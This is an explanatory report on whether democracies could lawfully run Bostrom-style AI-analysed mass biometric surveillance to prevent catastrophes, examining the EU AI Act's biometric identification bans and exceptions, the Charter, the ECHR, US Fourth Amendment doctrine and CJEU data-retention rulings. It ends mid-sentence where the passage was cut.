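# Legal barriers to AI-analyzed mass biometric surveillance in democracies

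## What would catastrophe-prevention surveillance do, and which laws would it meet?

Biometric surveillance uses machines to measure people's bodies or behavior, such as a face, a gait or a voice, to recognize them or judge what they are doing. It becomes mass surveillance when the machines measure everyone within range, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. Governments have long been able to put cameras in a street, but the number of officers who could watch the screens limited how much they could monitor. AI that interprets the footage loosens that limit.

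Some writers on catastrophic risk argue that if technology ever lets one person kill millions, a state may have to use such systems to watch its whole population and stop that person in time. This report calls a system used this way a preventive regime. No democracy runs one. Whether a democracy lawfully could depends on what the system does to people and which courts would hear their complaints.

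### The High-tech Panopticon

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known picture of a preventive regime. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main counterfactual example, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Every city would then survive only as long as nobody wanted to destroy it, and Bostrom thinks somebody always would. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would wreck civilization even if they were badly harmed too, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.

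The usual defenses work poorly against them. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin. Secrecy fails once other scientists rediscover the method. Controls on materials work tolerably for plutonium but are useless for glass and batteries. The remaining option is to catch people after they start preparing and before they finish.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" vignette describes how a state might do this. Everyone wears around the neck a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to an officer at a monitoring station staffed around the clock. The officer watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better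 view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors can take over, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles, so monitoring continues at home.

To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, while AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens vote to pass it on. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumed future price, and Bostrom does not estimate what the equipment would cost.

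In the paper, Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he concedes that such a system could help despots put down rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. He told the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, in "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor", that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that vulnerability to a black ball is one reason in favor of it, which other reasons might outweigh.

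Bostrom imagines a pathogen that a single malicious person could use to start a pandemic that kills billions. He writes that a state that declined to monitor its citizens in that situation, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. If he is right, a country's privacy law is also a risk to its neighbors, so it matters what surveillance that law would permit.

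### Six steps, applied to everyone

For legal purposes "surveillance" is too coarse a word, because a court may accept one part of a system and strike down another. A preventive regime has to do six things:

1. **Capture.** Cameras and microphones record people, indoors and out.
2. **Identify.** The system ties a recording to a particular person. A tag issued to one person does this for its wearer by default; a street camera needs face or gait recognition.
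3. **Store.** Bostrom gives no retention period, but nobody can release a hidden face to a later investigation unless the system has kept it.
4. **Classify by machine.** Software sorts behavior into harmless and suspicious, and most recordings never get further than this.
5. **Review by humans.** An officer looks at what the software has flagged.
6. **Intervene.** The state questions, searches, disarms or arrests someone.

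Ordinary policing starts from a crime or a suspect. Catastrophe prevention cannot, because the person it must stop may have no record, accomplices or history of threats. Bostrom mentions a cheaper variant in which only listed "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, but that protects only against people already on the list. The general version needs what lawyers call bulk surveillance, which collects data on many people of no interest to reach the few who matter.

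In a hypothetical country of 80 million people, one would-be destroyer per million makes 80 in all. If the software caught all 80 and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 over a year, it would flag about 8,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom uses the same ratio when he guesses that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Human review is meant to reduce that number before anyone is harmed, but it requires officers to investigate thousands of innocent people.

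### Whose law, and who can change it

EU legislation is the most detailed layer of law. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies to public bodies and private firms. Its bans include some police uses of face recognition in public places. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on its interpretation.

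Legislators can also rewrite the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed a set of amendments in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament approved them on June 16, 2026, with 423 votes in favor, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the changes took effect on July 27 and were the first formal amendments to the Act. They postponed the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases to August 2028, and banned AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The process took eight months, and a majority in Parliament and a weighted majority of national governments could use it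 again to loosen or tighten the rules on face recognition.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above EU legislation and protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under its final articles, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights publishes as *Title VII General provisions*, the Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". A purely national measure can therefore fall outside the Charter, and governments have fought hard over where that limit lies. Where the Charter applies, the Luxembourg court can annul an EU law that violates it, and national courts must set aside conflicting national rules. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. Every member state must agree to and ratify a revision of those treaties, as the EU's legal database explains in EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties*,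 so a single government can block a change.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty with its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and all 27 members of the EU. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) requires each state to secure the listed rights for everyone within its jurisdiction. A person who claims to be a victim must try the national courts first, and then has four months from the final decision there to apply to Strasbourg. The state must obey the judgment, and a committee of governments supervises whether it does. No state can rewrite the Convention alone, but any state can leave on six months' notice, so leaving is much easier than amending it. For an EU member, leaving would achieve less than it seems, because EU Charter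 rights that correspond to Convention rights must protect people at least as much as the Convention does. The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the Charter would not provide that protection there.

National constitutions can be stricter than either European text. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforces the Basic Law, which parliament can amend only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

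In the United States, the main barrier is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It originally restrained only the federal government, but the Supreme Court extended it to state and local police in 1949 and 1961, as the Heritage Foundation's *Searches and Seizures* recounts. It does not restrain private companies. *The Fourth Amendment State Agency Requirement* (Gray, 2024) questions that limit. Courts at every level enforce the amendment, most often when a criminal defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence. A system that aims to interrupt attacks might produce few such defendants, so its opponents would more likely have to sue to stop it.

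Congress can pass or repeal an ordinary law by simple majority. Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* explains that a constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states. For a preventive regime, this is the most important difference, because a legislature could repeal a statutory ban within months of a frightening attack, but the constitutional right behind it would remain in force.

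However, judges can change that right without an amendment. Only five of the nine justices supported the majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about phone location records, and the principal dissent attacked the 2018 precedent on which that opinion relied.

### The tests the courts apply

European courts first ask whether the state has interfered with a right. The threshold is low, because any official act that affects the right counts as an interference. The harder question is whether the interference is justified. Under Article 8 of the Convention, an interference with private life must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime. The Charter requires a legal basis, respect for the "essence" of the right, and proportionality. A proportionate measure is suitable for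 its aim, goes no further than necessary, and does no more harm than the aim justifies.

Suppose a city records the name of everyone who enters its metro for a year, to catch a gang of pickpockets. That interferes with the private life of every passenger. If a statute authorizes the scheme, it has a legal basis. Its aim is legitimate, and the records might well help. But a month of plainclothes officers on the worst platforms would probably work as well, so the scheme is not necessary. Even if nothing milder worked, recording every passenger's movements for a year would be a large intrusion compared with the harm of some stolen wallets.

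The last objection is much weaker when the target is someone building a weapon that could kill a million people rather than a pickpocket, and a government defending a preventive regime would argue this. The dispute would then shift to necessity, where the regime's opponents could draw on Bostrom's critics. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance and working against radicalization, and warns that expanded surveillance could itself radicalize people. Bostrom also lists milder measures, such as background checks in laboratories and tighter control of DNA synthesis, but says they cover only some scenarios. A court would have to decide whether partial coverage is enough when the danger that would justify going further is still hypothetical. The Charter also protects the essence of a right, a limit that no aim, however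 grave, can outweigh.

American courts first decide whether the government conducted a search and, if it did, whether the search was reasonable. The Supreme Court kept these questions separate in *Chatrie*. Physical trespass on private property to gather information can be a search, and so can intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Watching a man walk down the street is normally not a search, so the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict it. But the Court held in 2001 that police conduct a search when they point a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from inside.

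The US Courts' *What Does the Fourth Amendment Mean?* describes the reasonableness of a search as a balance between the intrusion and the government's interests. For searches aimed at evidence of a crime, courts have mostly settled that balance with a rule. Police need a warrant from a neutral magistrate, with probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence) and particularity (a precise description of what they may search). A warrant to watch everyone would meet neither requirement. A government defending preventive surveillance would therefore have to argue that its steps are not searches, or that the surveillance falls under an exception to the warrant rule.

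The first question in US law is whether the surveillance is a search. If a court finds that it isn't, the government doesn't have to justify it under the Fourth Amendment, however many people it watches. In Europe, mass monitoring almost always counts as an interference, so the dispute is usually over whether it is justified.

### Recognizing a person, or checking a claim

The AI Act also separates identification from verification. Verification compares one person with one stored record, as when a phone checks whether a face is its owner's or a passport gate checks a traveler against the passport. Identification compares a person's biometric data with those of people "stored in a database" to establish who the person is, according to the statutory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A camera at a station entrance that compares passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people does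 this. The Act calls it remote biometric identification (RBI) when it works without the person's active involvement, usually at a distance.

The law treats verification more lightly because it is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, according to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, an explanatory passage of the Act. RBI, by contrast, can process large numbers of people who have done nothing to invite it. Even a search for one fugitive scans every passerby, as a contributor notes in Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. The recital also distinguishes real-time RBI, which uses live or nearly live material, from "post" RBI, which uses older recordings, and warns against evading the real-time rules by adding a short delay. A preventive regime needs real-time RBI because it must identify attackers before they act.

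Bostrom's tag fits these categories awkwardly. Checking each morning that the right person is wearing it looks like verification, though the check would feed continuous monitoring rather than just unlock a device. Naming strangers who pass in front of its cameras would be identification. But the whole scheme depends on software judging from a person's hands whether something dangerous is under way, and that need not involve a name.

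## What does the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it leave open?

The AI Act is strictest about police who identify people by their faces as they pass in the street. Article 5 lists the banned practices, and Article 5(1)(h) covers real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording with this year's changes marked. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest guide to what Article 5 means and works through dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that enforce the Act.

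### What the ban covers

Point (h) applies when police, or someone acting for them, use an RBI system in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. If any of these elements is missing, the ban does not apply.

The ban covers only use, so a company may sell a live face recognition system and a police force may install it. In an example from the European Commission, police fit a city's main station with cameras capable of face recognition. They need no authorization under the Act to install the cameras, but they need it each time they use them to identify people. A state could therefore build much of the hardware for a preventive regime years before it was allowed to use it for identification.

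Whether biometric identification is "remote" depends less on distance than on whether the person actively takes part. Someone who looks into a biometric ticket gate takes part, while someone who passes under a ceiling camera in the same metro station does not, even if a sign gives notice of the camera. Remote biometric identification (RBI) can include systems that recognize faces, gait, voice or typing rhythm, and software that follows a suspect through the streets. All of these systems depend on a reference database.

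Identification stops being "real-time" after a significant delay, but the Act does not specify how long that is. In the European Commission's view, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Screening visitors as they enter a concert is real-time RBI, while running the same software on the footage after the show to find out who started a fight is post RBI. An officer who secretly photographs a passerby with a phone and sends the picture for an immediate search may also breach the ban.

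A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an indefinite number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. The term covers streets, shops, stadiums, trains and forests, but not homes, prisons, border checkpoints, workplaces with badge entry or anything online. People would also wear Bostrom's freedom tag at home, where this ban would not apply, but other laws protect the home more strongly than the street.

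Law enforcement includes preventing crimes and threats to public security, so it covers a preventive regime run by police. Police could not avoid the ban by hiring a contractor, because a transport company or sports federation that watches crowds on police instructions acts on behalf of the police.

### The exceptions, and how much the size of a threat counts

Police may still use real-time RBI where it is strictly necessary to do one of three things:

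1. search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. prevent "a specific, substantial and imminent threat to the life or physical safety" of people, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
3. locate or identify a person suspected of a crime listed in the Act's Annex II, if that crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

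A government defending preventive surveillance would rely on the exception for threats, which sets a lower threshold for terrorism than for other dangers. A terrorist attack need only be foreseeable, while a threat to life must be imminent. The European Commission interprets "imminent" to mean that the threat could materialize at any moment and requires immediate action.

However, both kinds of threat require evidence of a particular danger. In the Commission's example of a specific threat, a former student plans a deadly attack on his old university, and police know the target, the weapons and that the attack will happen soon. The word "foreseeable" comes from Court of Justice rulings on data retention, which require a state to point to sufficiently concrete circumstances. A high national terrorism alert level is not enough by itself, because the threat must be of an attack, not just of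 terrorism in general.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance does not supply that kind of evidence. He worries that among many millions of people somebody will eventually try to cause a catastrophe, but the guidelines exclude hypothetical threats and general dangers from the exception. The Act does require police to consider, before using the system, how serious, probable and large the harm would be without it, and a pandemic weapon would count for far more than a knife. But police must first show that an exception applies, and the scale of a possible catastrophe does not replace the evidence they need for that.

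Annex II has sixteen entries, including murder, sabotage, environmental crime, and trafficking in weapons or nuclear materials, but it does not mention biological weapons. A person who cultures a dangerous pathogen would be covered mainly by the entry for terrorism. The guidelines refer to the EU's 2017 directive for the definition of terrorism, which includes making, possessing and researching biological weapons if the person aims to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilize a country. Someone who wants to wreck civilization would almost certainly meet that test, but for a reckless hobbyist with no such aim, police would have to check whether another entry applied.

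This omission matters little for prevention, because the exception for threats does not depend on Annex II. Police who have concrete evidence of a planned release can use the exception regardless of which crime the release would be.

### Must police know whom they are looking for?

Under Article 5(2), police may use real-time RBI "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Read literally, that rules out searching for an unknown person. The European Commission reads it more loosely in terrorism cases, noting that the exception for threats, unlike the other two, does not refer to a particular person, because its purpose is to stop an attack. On this reading, police may use face recognition to find and follow "terrorists on the move", meaning several people connected with one plot, when it is unclear where they will strike.

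Police also do not need to know which member of a group will carry out an attack. In the Commission's example, they have facts about a terrorist group's plan for a specific time and place, and a reference database of its members' biometric data. The Commission is slightly inconsistent about the place, which it assumes is known in one passage and unknown in another.

So in terrorism cases the target can be a group, and police need not know the attacker's name. The limit still restricts police somewhat. The Commission describes it as a safeguard against mass surveillance and writes that authorities should approve live RBI only for targeted individuals. The need for a database restricts police further, because a lone attacker who has never come to their attention is in no database of suspects. Police could instead compare every passerby with the national passport register, but the guidelines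 exclude such indiscriminate identification, and a name from a passport would not show who was dangerous. Lawful RBI is therefore least useful against the kind of attacker Bostrom most fears.

A court could also read Article 5(2) more strictly than the Commission does, and hold police to the literal words.

### What has to happen before police switch it on

Police may use live RBI under the exceptions in Article 5 only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law must specify which exceptions police may use and for which crimes. It may be stricter than the Act but not looser, and the government must notify the Commission of it within 30 days.

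The Commission has promised to publish these laws on a website, but it is unclear how many states have passed one. The matter was still in dispute in Italy at the end of July 2026, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026).

Next, the police force must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the technology, the source of the reference database, the groups of people the cameras will record, the risks to them, and how people can complain if the system misidentifies them. As part of the assessment, the force also has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The force then registers the system in a non-public part of an EU database.

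Each use needs prior authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority. A prosecutor involved in the investigation is not independent enough. Whoever authorizes the use must see objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the period, area and people strictly necessary.

In an emergency, police may start before a judge approves, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when police switch on the cameras' identification function and the system makes its first comparison. An emergency means that getting approval beforehand was objectively impossible. If the judge refuses, police must stop at once and delete all the data, including any reference database they built for that search. The emergency rule only lets police delay the judge's approval and the registration. They still need a national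 law that permits the use.

Police may not make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone, such as an arrest, based only on a match from the system. They must report each use to the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. Both authorities send yearly figures to the Commission.

Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025). Each member state decides to what extent to fine its own public bodies. Someone whom the police have scanned unlawfully can seek an injunction in a national court without waiting for a regulator, because the bans have direct effect.

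### A planned release in one city

Suppose police in an EU country learn on a Thursday that one of the eleven members of an extremist group intends to release a pathogen in a city's metro over the weekend. They have photographs of all eleven but do not know which of them will carry it. The country's enabling law includes the exception for threats.

The police may ask a judge to let them run live face recognition in the metro stations, and perhaps at the railway stations where the group is likely to arrive, until the metro closes on Sunday night. The watchlist would hold eleven faces. If the tip came an hour before the attack, the police could begin at once and apply for permission afterwards. If the plotters postponed the attack, the police could ask for an extension, but they would have to show that the threat continued.

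Police could not use the opportunity to look for other people. The European Commission gives the example of police outside a football stadium with a watchlist that mixes suspected burglars, fraudsters, serious criminals, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people with mental illness. Some of these people might justify live remote biometric identification, but the Commission considers the whole use illegal because the list is too unspecific and has no connection with the match.

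The cameras would still scan every passenger. If two million people passed them that weekend and the software wrongly matched one in 100,000, it would produce 20 false alerts. Officers would have to check each alert against whatever else they knew before deciding whether to arrest anybody.

It is less clear whether police could cover the entire city. The Commission writes that the area should not be a whole city or country "under normal circumstances", which leaves some room for exceptions. A contagious pathogen is dangerous wherever the attacker releases it, so police who knew the target city but not the release site could reasonably argue for covering every transport hub, and conceivably more, for a few days.

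If the suspect were a stranger, police would first need a face to put on a watchlist. In an example from the guidelines, witnesses describe a burglar, and police make a facial composite and pull photographs of people who resemble it from a custody database. They then run live recognition around the neighborhood for a weekend. The Commission rejects this use only because burglary is not in Annex II. The same method might be allowed for a foreseeable terrorist attack, but only if someone had seen the attacker.

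Permanent nationwide scanning would fail nearly every condition. It would not be tied to a particular threat, target, area or end date, and requiring a judge to approve "each use" would make no sense for a system that never switched off. The Commission says police may not run live face recognition even on a single street for general security or crime prevention, because that would monitor everyone constantly and without a time limit.

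The ban also covers scanning a festival crowd in the hope of finding wanted people, which is close to how British police use the technology. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists police using cameras to look for wanted people in a shopping mall as an example of banned use.

### Identification from recordings

The Act allows post RBI but classifies it as high-risk, which means its makers and users must meet extra duties. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime, such as comparing a robber's face in a shop's video with a police database.

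Article 26(10) also prohibits untargeted use. Police must be able to link a search to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a missing person, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a crime. These rules are much looser than those for live identification, because they cover any crime, however minor, and police need no special enabling law under Article 5. Legal commentators noticed the contrast early, including in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024).

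A government might try to exploit the difference between real-time and post RBI by recording everyone and identifying them later. If a delay counts as significant once people have moved on, a system that named everybody in a station an hour late could arguably count as post RBI. The state would lose the chance to stop an attacker in the station, but it would gain a record of where everybody went, which it could use to spot preparations that take weeks. A court might treat the delay as an attempt to evade the real-time rules. If it didn't, the ban on untargeted use would have to stop the system, because naming everybody has no link to any particular crime.

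That ban is not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a set of amendments that took effect in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. RBI is on that list, so the delay also covers the safeguards in Article 26(10) and the rule that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

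Until then, the main EU limit on police searches of recorded faces is the 2016 directive on police data, which permits the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary. A system that identified everyone would be hard to justify under that standard, but the directive contains no express prohibition like the Act's.

The amendments did not change the text of point (h), which covers live identification, or its conditions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that they do not suspend or defer any existing ban. They added two bans, one on sexual images made without consent and one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, neither of which affects a preventive regime. Article 5 now lists ten bans, by the count in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new ones apply from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's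 communications regulator.

### Face recognition at Budapest Pride

The best-known test of the line between live and later identification came from Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, banned public gatherings that violate the country's 2021 "child protection" law, which restricts the depiction of homosexuality to minors. The ban targeted the annual Pride march. Attending a banned march became an infraction, an offense less serious than a crime, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Parliament also let police use face recognition to identify people who commit any infraction.

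Digital rights groups argued that this violated Article 5. Police who identify marchers during a march are using real-time RBI in a public space for law enforcement, and none of the exceptions fits. Walking in a parade does not threaten anyone's life, and an infraction punished by a fine is neither listed in Annex II nor punishable by four years in prison. The groups added that Hungary's system could compare images quickly enough to count as real-time, and that nothing in the new law required police to wait before running the comparison.

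This argument is strong against live identification but weak when police identify people later from recordings. The European Commission's guidelines, published a month before the Hungarian vote, describe a very similar case. Police want to identify a protester who organized a march without notifying the city, an offense punishable by up to six months in prison. After the march, they compare footage from street cameras with photographs on social media. The Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this. It adds that the search may fail the separate test of strict necessity under the police data directive, and cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment against Russia over a similar identification. Hungary could therefore have defended itself against the Article 5 charge by filming the crowd and waiting until the next day to identify people.

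In 2025 the Commission said it was examining the Hungarian rules, but it is unclear whether the examination led to any action. Budapest Pride went ahead that June in defiance of the ban and drew a very large crowd.

Hungary now has a new government under Péter Magyar, and people marched again on June 27, 2026. In September, the government moved to amend the child protection law after a ruling by an EU court, according to Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law* (2026). In October, lawmakers voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from it, as Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the reforms an important but unfinished step.

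These reforms may not end the police power to use face recognition for infractions. Parliament extended that power to deal with one march, but the extension covers petty offenses in general, possibly including littering and noise. It could therefore outlive the ban on Pride, and it is unclear whether the new parliament has repealed it.

### Judging behavior without naming anyone

The Act leaves a lot of automated classification open. Software that monitors what people do without trying to identify them is not remote biometric identification (RBI), so police can run it continuously in public places without a judge's approval under Article 5.

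One of the European Commission's examples comes close to a preventive regime. In it, an AI system flags suspicious, dangerous behavior in a crowd that suggests someone is preparing a crime, and a human meaningfully assesses the flag before anyone acts. The Commission places this outside the Act's ban on crime prediction because the judgment relies on what the person is actually doing. The ban also does not cover acoustic sensors that detect gunshots and direct officers to the location. Nor does it cover systems that predict which districts will have more burglaries, as long as police do not use a district's score to rate the people who live there.

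The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers software that infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face, voice or gait. The Act bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police may scan a football crowd for signs of aggression if they follow the rules for high-risk systems, but they may not use an alert from that scan to trigger live face recognition of the fans in that part of the stadium.

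As this last example shows, a regime based on behavior would run into the ban again when police tried to identify someone automatically in real time. Suppose software flags a man handling sealed vials in a park. The Act allows the software to do this, an officer to look at the footage, and police to walk over and speak to him. But police may not automatically run his face against a national database in real time unless someone has first established that he is linked to a specific threat or a listed crime, and has obtained authorization or claimed urgency.

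Other bans in Article 5 restrict how the state could decide whom to watch. Point (d) prohibits AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Commission gives the example of software that rates people's risk of terrorism by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, such as evidence that two suspects discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. Adding a token fact to a personality profile does not avoid the ban, because the factors besides profiling must be real and substantial.

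Whether the Act permits Bostrom's cheaper variant, in which only listed people wear tags, would depend on this distinction. A state could let officers compile the list from threats people had made and materials they had bought, with AI helping to sort the evidence, but it could not let software compile the list from everyone's background and temperament.

Point (e) bans using AI to build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. A state could not assemble a gallery of its residents from street cameras or social media, even group by group to disguise the result. The ban does not cover passport and driver's license photographs that a government already holds, because it doesn't need to scrape them.

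Point (g) bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality. A system that guessed people's religion from their faces to find potential attackers would violate it.

### Private cameras

A supermarket that uses live face recognition on its own initiative to spot known shoplifters does not breach point (h), because it is protecting its own interests and not enforcing the law for the state. It would breach point (h) if the police had asked it to run the search for them. The European Commission treats a private body as acting for the police if the police direct all the major aspects of the work and supervise it.

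This gap could in theory allow a preventive regime if shops, landlords and arenas each ran their own recognition systems and volunteered what they found. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, makes that difficult because it normally forbids companies to process biometric data without explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. Dutch regulators stopped a supermarket from scanning its customers, French and Spanish authorities objected to face recognition at football grounds, and a court in Marseille ruled against a trial in two high schools because badges would have been enough. A government could pass a law giving firms that legal basis, but it would then be hard to argue that they were acting on their own behalf.

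### Opt-outs and national security

Protocols to the EU treaties allow Ireland and Denmark to opt out of parts of these rules. Ireland may choose not to apply the ban on live RBI by police or the procedures attached to it. Denmark has a wider choice and may decline to apply in full the bans that rest on the EU's data protection powers, including those on police use of biometric categorization and crime prediction.

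The largest gap, open to all 27 member states, is Article 2(3), which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization uses them. The European Commission accepts that the Act does not apply if an intelligence agency runs live face recognition to gather intelligence, or tells a private company to do so. Such use would not have to meet any of the conditions above, including the judge's approval and the ban on scanning a whole country.

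Preventing mass destruction fits the national security exclusion well. The Court of Justice describes national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing terrorism and other direct threats to the population. A government that wanted a preventive surveillance regime would therefore have good reason to assign it to an intelligence service.

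The word "exclusively" makes the national security exemption hard to rely on. The Act covers police work to prevent threats to public security, including terrorism, and a system that serves both intelligence and policing has to comply. If a spy agency's cameras spotted a wanted burglar and the agency used them to help police catch him, the system would come under the Act for that use. To keep the system lawfully outside the Act, the agency would have to ignore nearly all the ordinary crime it recorded, year after year, despite political pressure to act on it. Arrests are also a problem, because the officers who stop and arrest a plotter will usually be police. The agency could pass them a warning, but if they used its system themselves to find the suspect in a crowd, that would be law enforcement.

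If a government used the system only for national security, the AI Act would not apply, but other EU law might. The Court of Justice has held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

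## May an EU state collect everyone's data to protect national security?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Many governments have read this to mean that EU law does not apply to their intelligence work. Nine of them, including France, Poland and the United Kingdom, argued this in *La Quadrature du Net*, a group of cases about French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies store records on all their customers. If they had won, an intelligence service that used the AI Act's national security exemption would also have been exempt from the EU Charter.

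The Court of Justice, or CJEU, rejected the argument in October 2020. Whether EU law applied depended on who was handling the data.

### Companies' data and the state's own

The EU law in question was the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which makes electronic communications confidential. It excludes "activities of the State" in fields such as defense and security, but it regulates phone and internet companies. A company that stores customer records on a government's orders is still processing data, so the CJEU held that such orders must meet the directive's conditions. Judges interpret those conditions in light of the Charter's rights to private life, data protection and free expression.

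On the same day, the Court decided *Privacy International*, a case about a British power to make telecom companies send bulk records to the intelligence agencies. The agencies searched the records themselves, but requiring the companies to transmit them was enough to bring the scheme under EU law. The CJEU's press release on both rulings, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), explains that EU law does not allow such general and indiscriminate transmission, even to safeguard national security.

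The same reasoning probably covers private cameras. The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to police who process data to prevent crime, but the CJEU noted that it does apply to private parties who do the same. If a government ordered shops, landlords and makers of doorbell cameras to film everyone and send the footage to an intelligence service, the Charter would therefore probably protect the people filmed.

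The Charter offers much less protection when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. Only national law then applies, together with the 2016 directive on police data where police are involved. The interception must still comply with the national constitution and the European Convention, which the Strasbourg court interprets more permissively. The police directive does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, which, according to its preamble, include the work of national security agencies.

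An intelligence service that issued Bostrom's freedom tags, owned the servers and staffed the monitoring stations might therefore never have to defend the scheme before the EU Court of Justice. But it would be difficult to run the scheme without compelling private firms to help. If the state made companies supply footage from the indoor sensors that take over from the tag, that part of the system would fall under EU law again.

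### How the Court came to allow an exception

The Court was very strict at first. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a 2006 directive that required companies to store all users' traffic and location data for six months to two years. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Tele2* (2016), the Court held that national laws could not impose the same general duty to store data, even to fight serious crime. Such laws covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any offense. They therefore made storage the rule, although the 2002 ePrivacy Directive required it to be the exception.

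Neither judgment dealt specifically with national security. The CJEU first did so in *La Quadrature du Net*, where it ranked the aims a government might have. Fighting crime in general justifies only interferences that are not serious. Fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security can justify serious interferences if the state targets them at particular people or places. National security, which clearly includes preventing an attack that could kill millions, ranks above both.

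To protect national security, a state may order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data, but only if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The state must normally show a connection between the data stored and the purpose of storing it. Most people's data has no such connection, but the Court held that the threat itself can establish one.

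Each order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the government may extend it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards work. Police may not use data stored for national security to prosecute ordinary crimes.

The 2020 judgment set different conditions for different measures:

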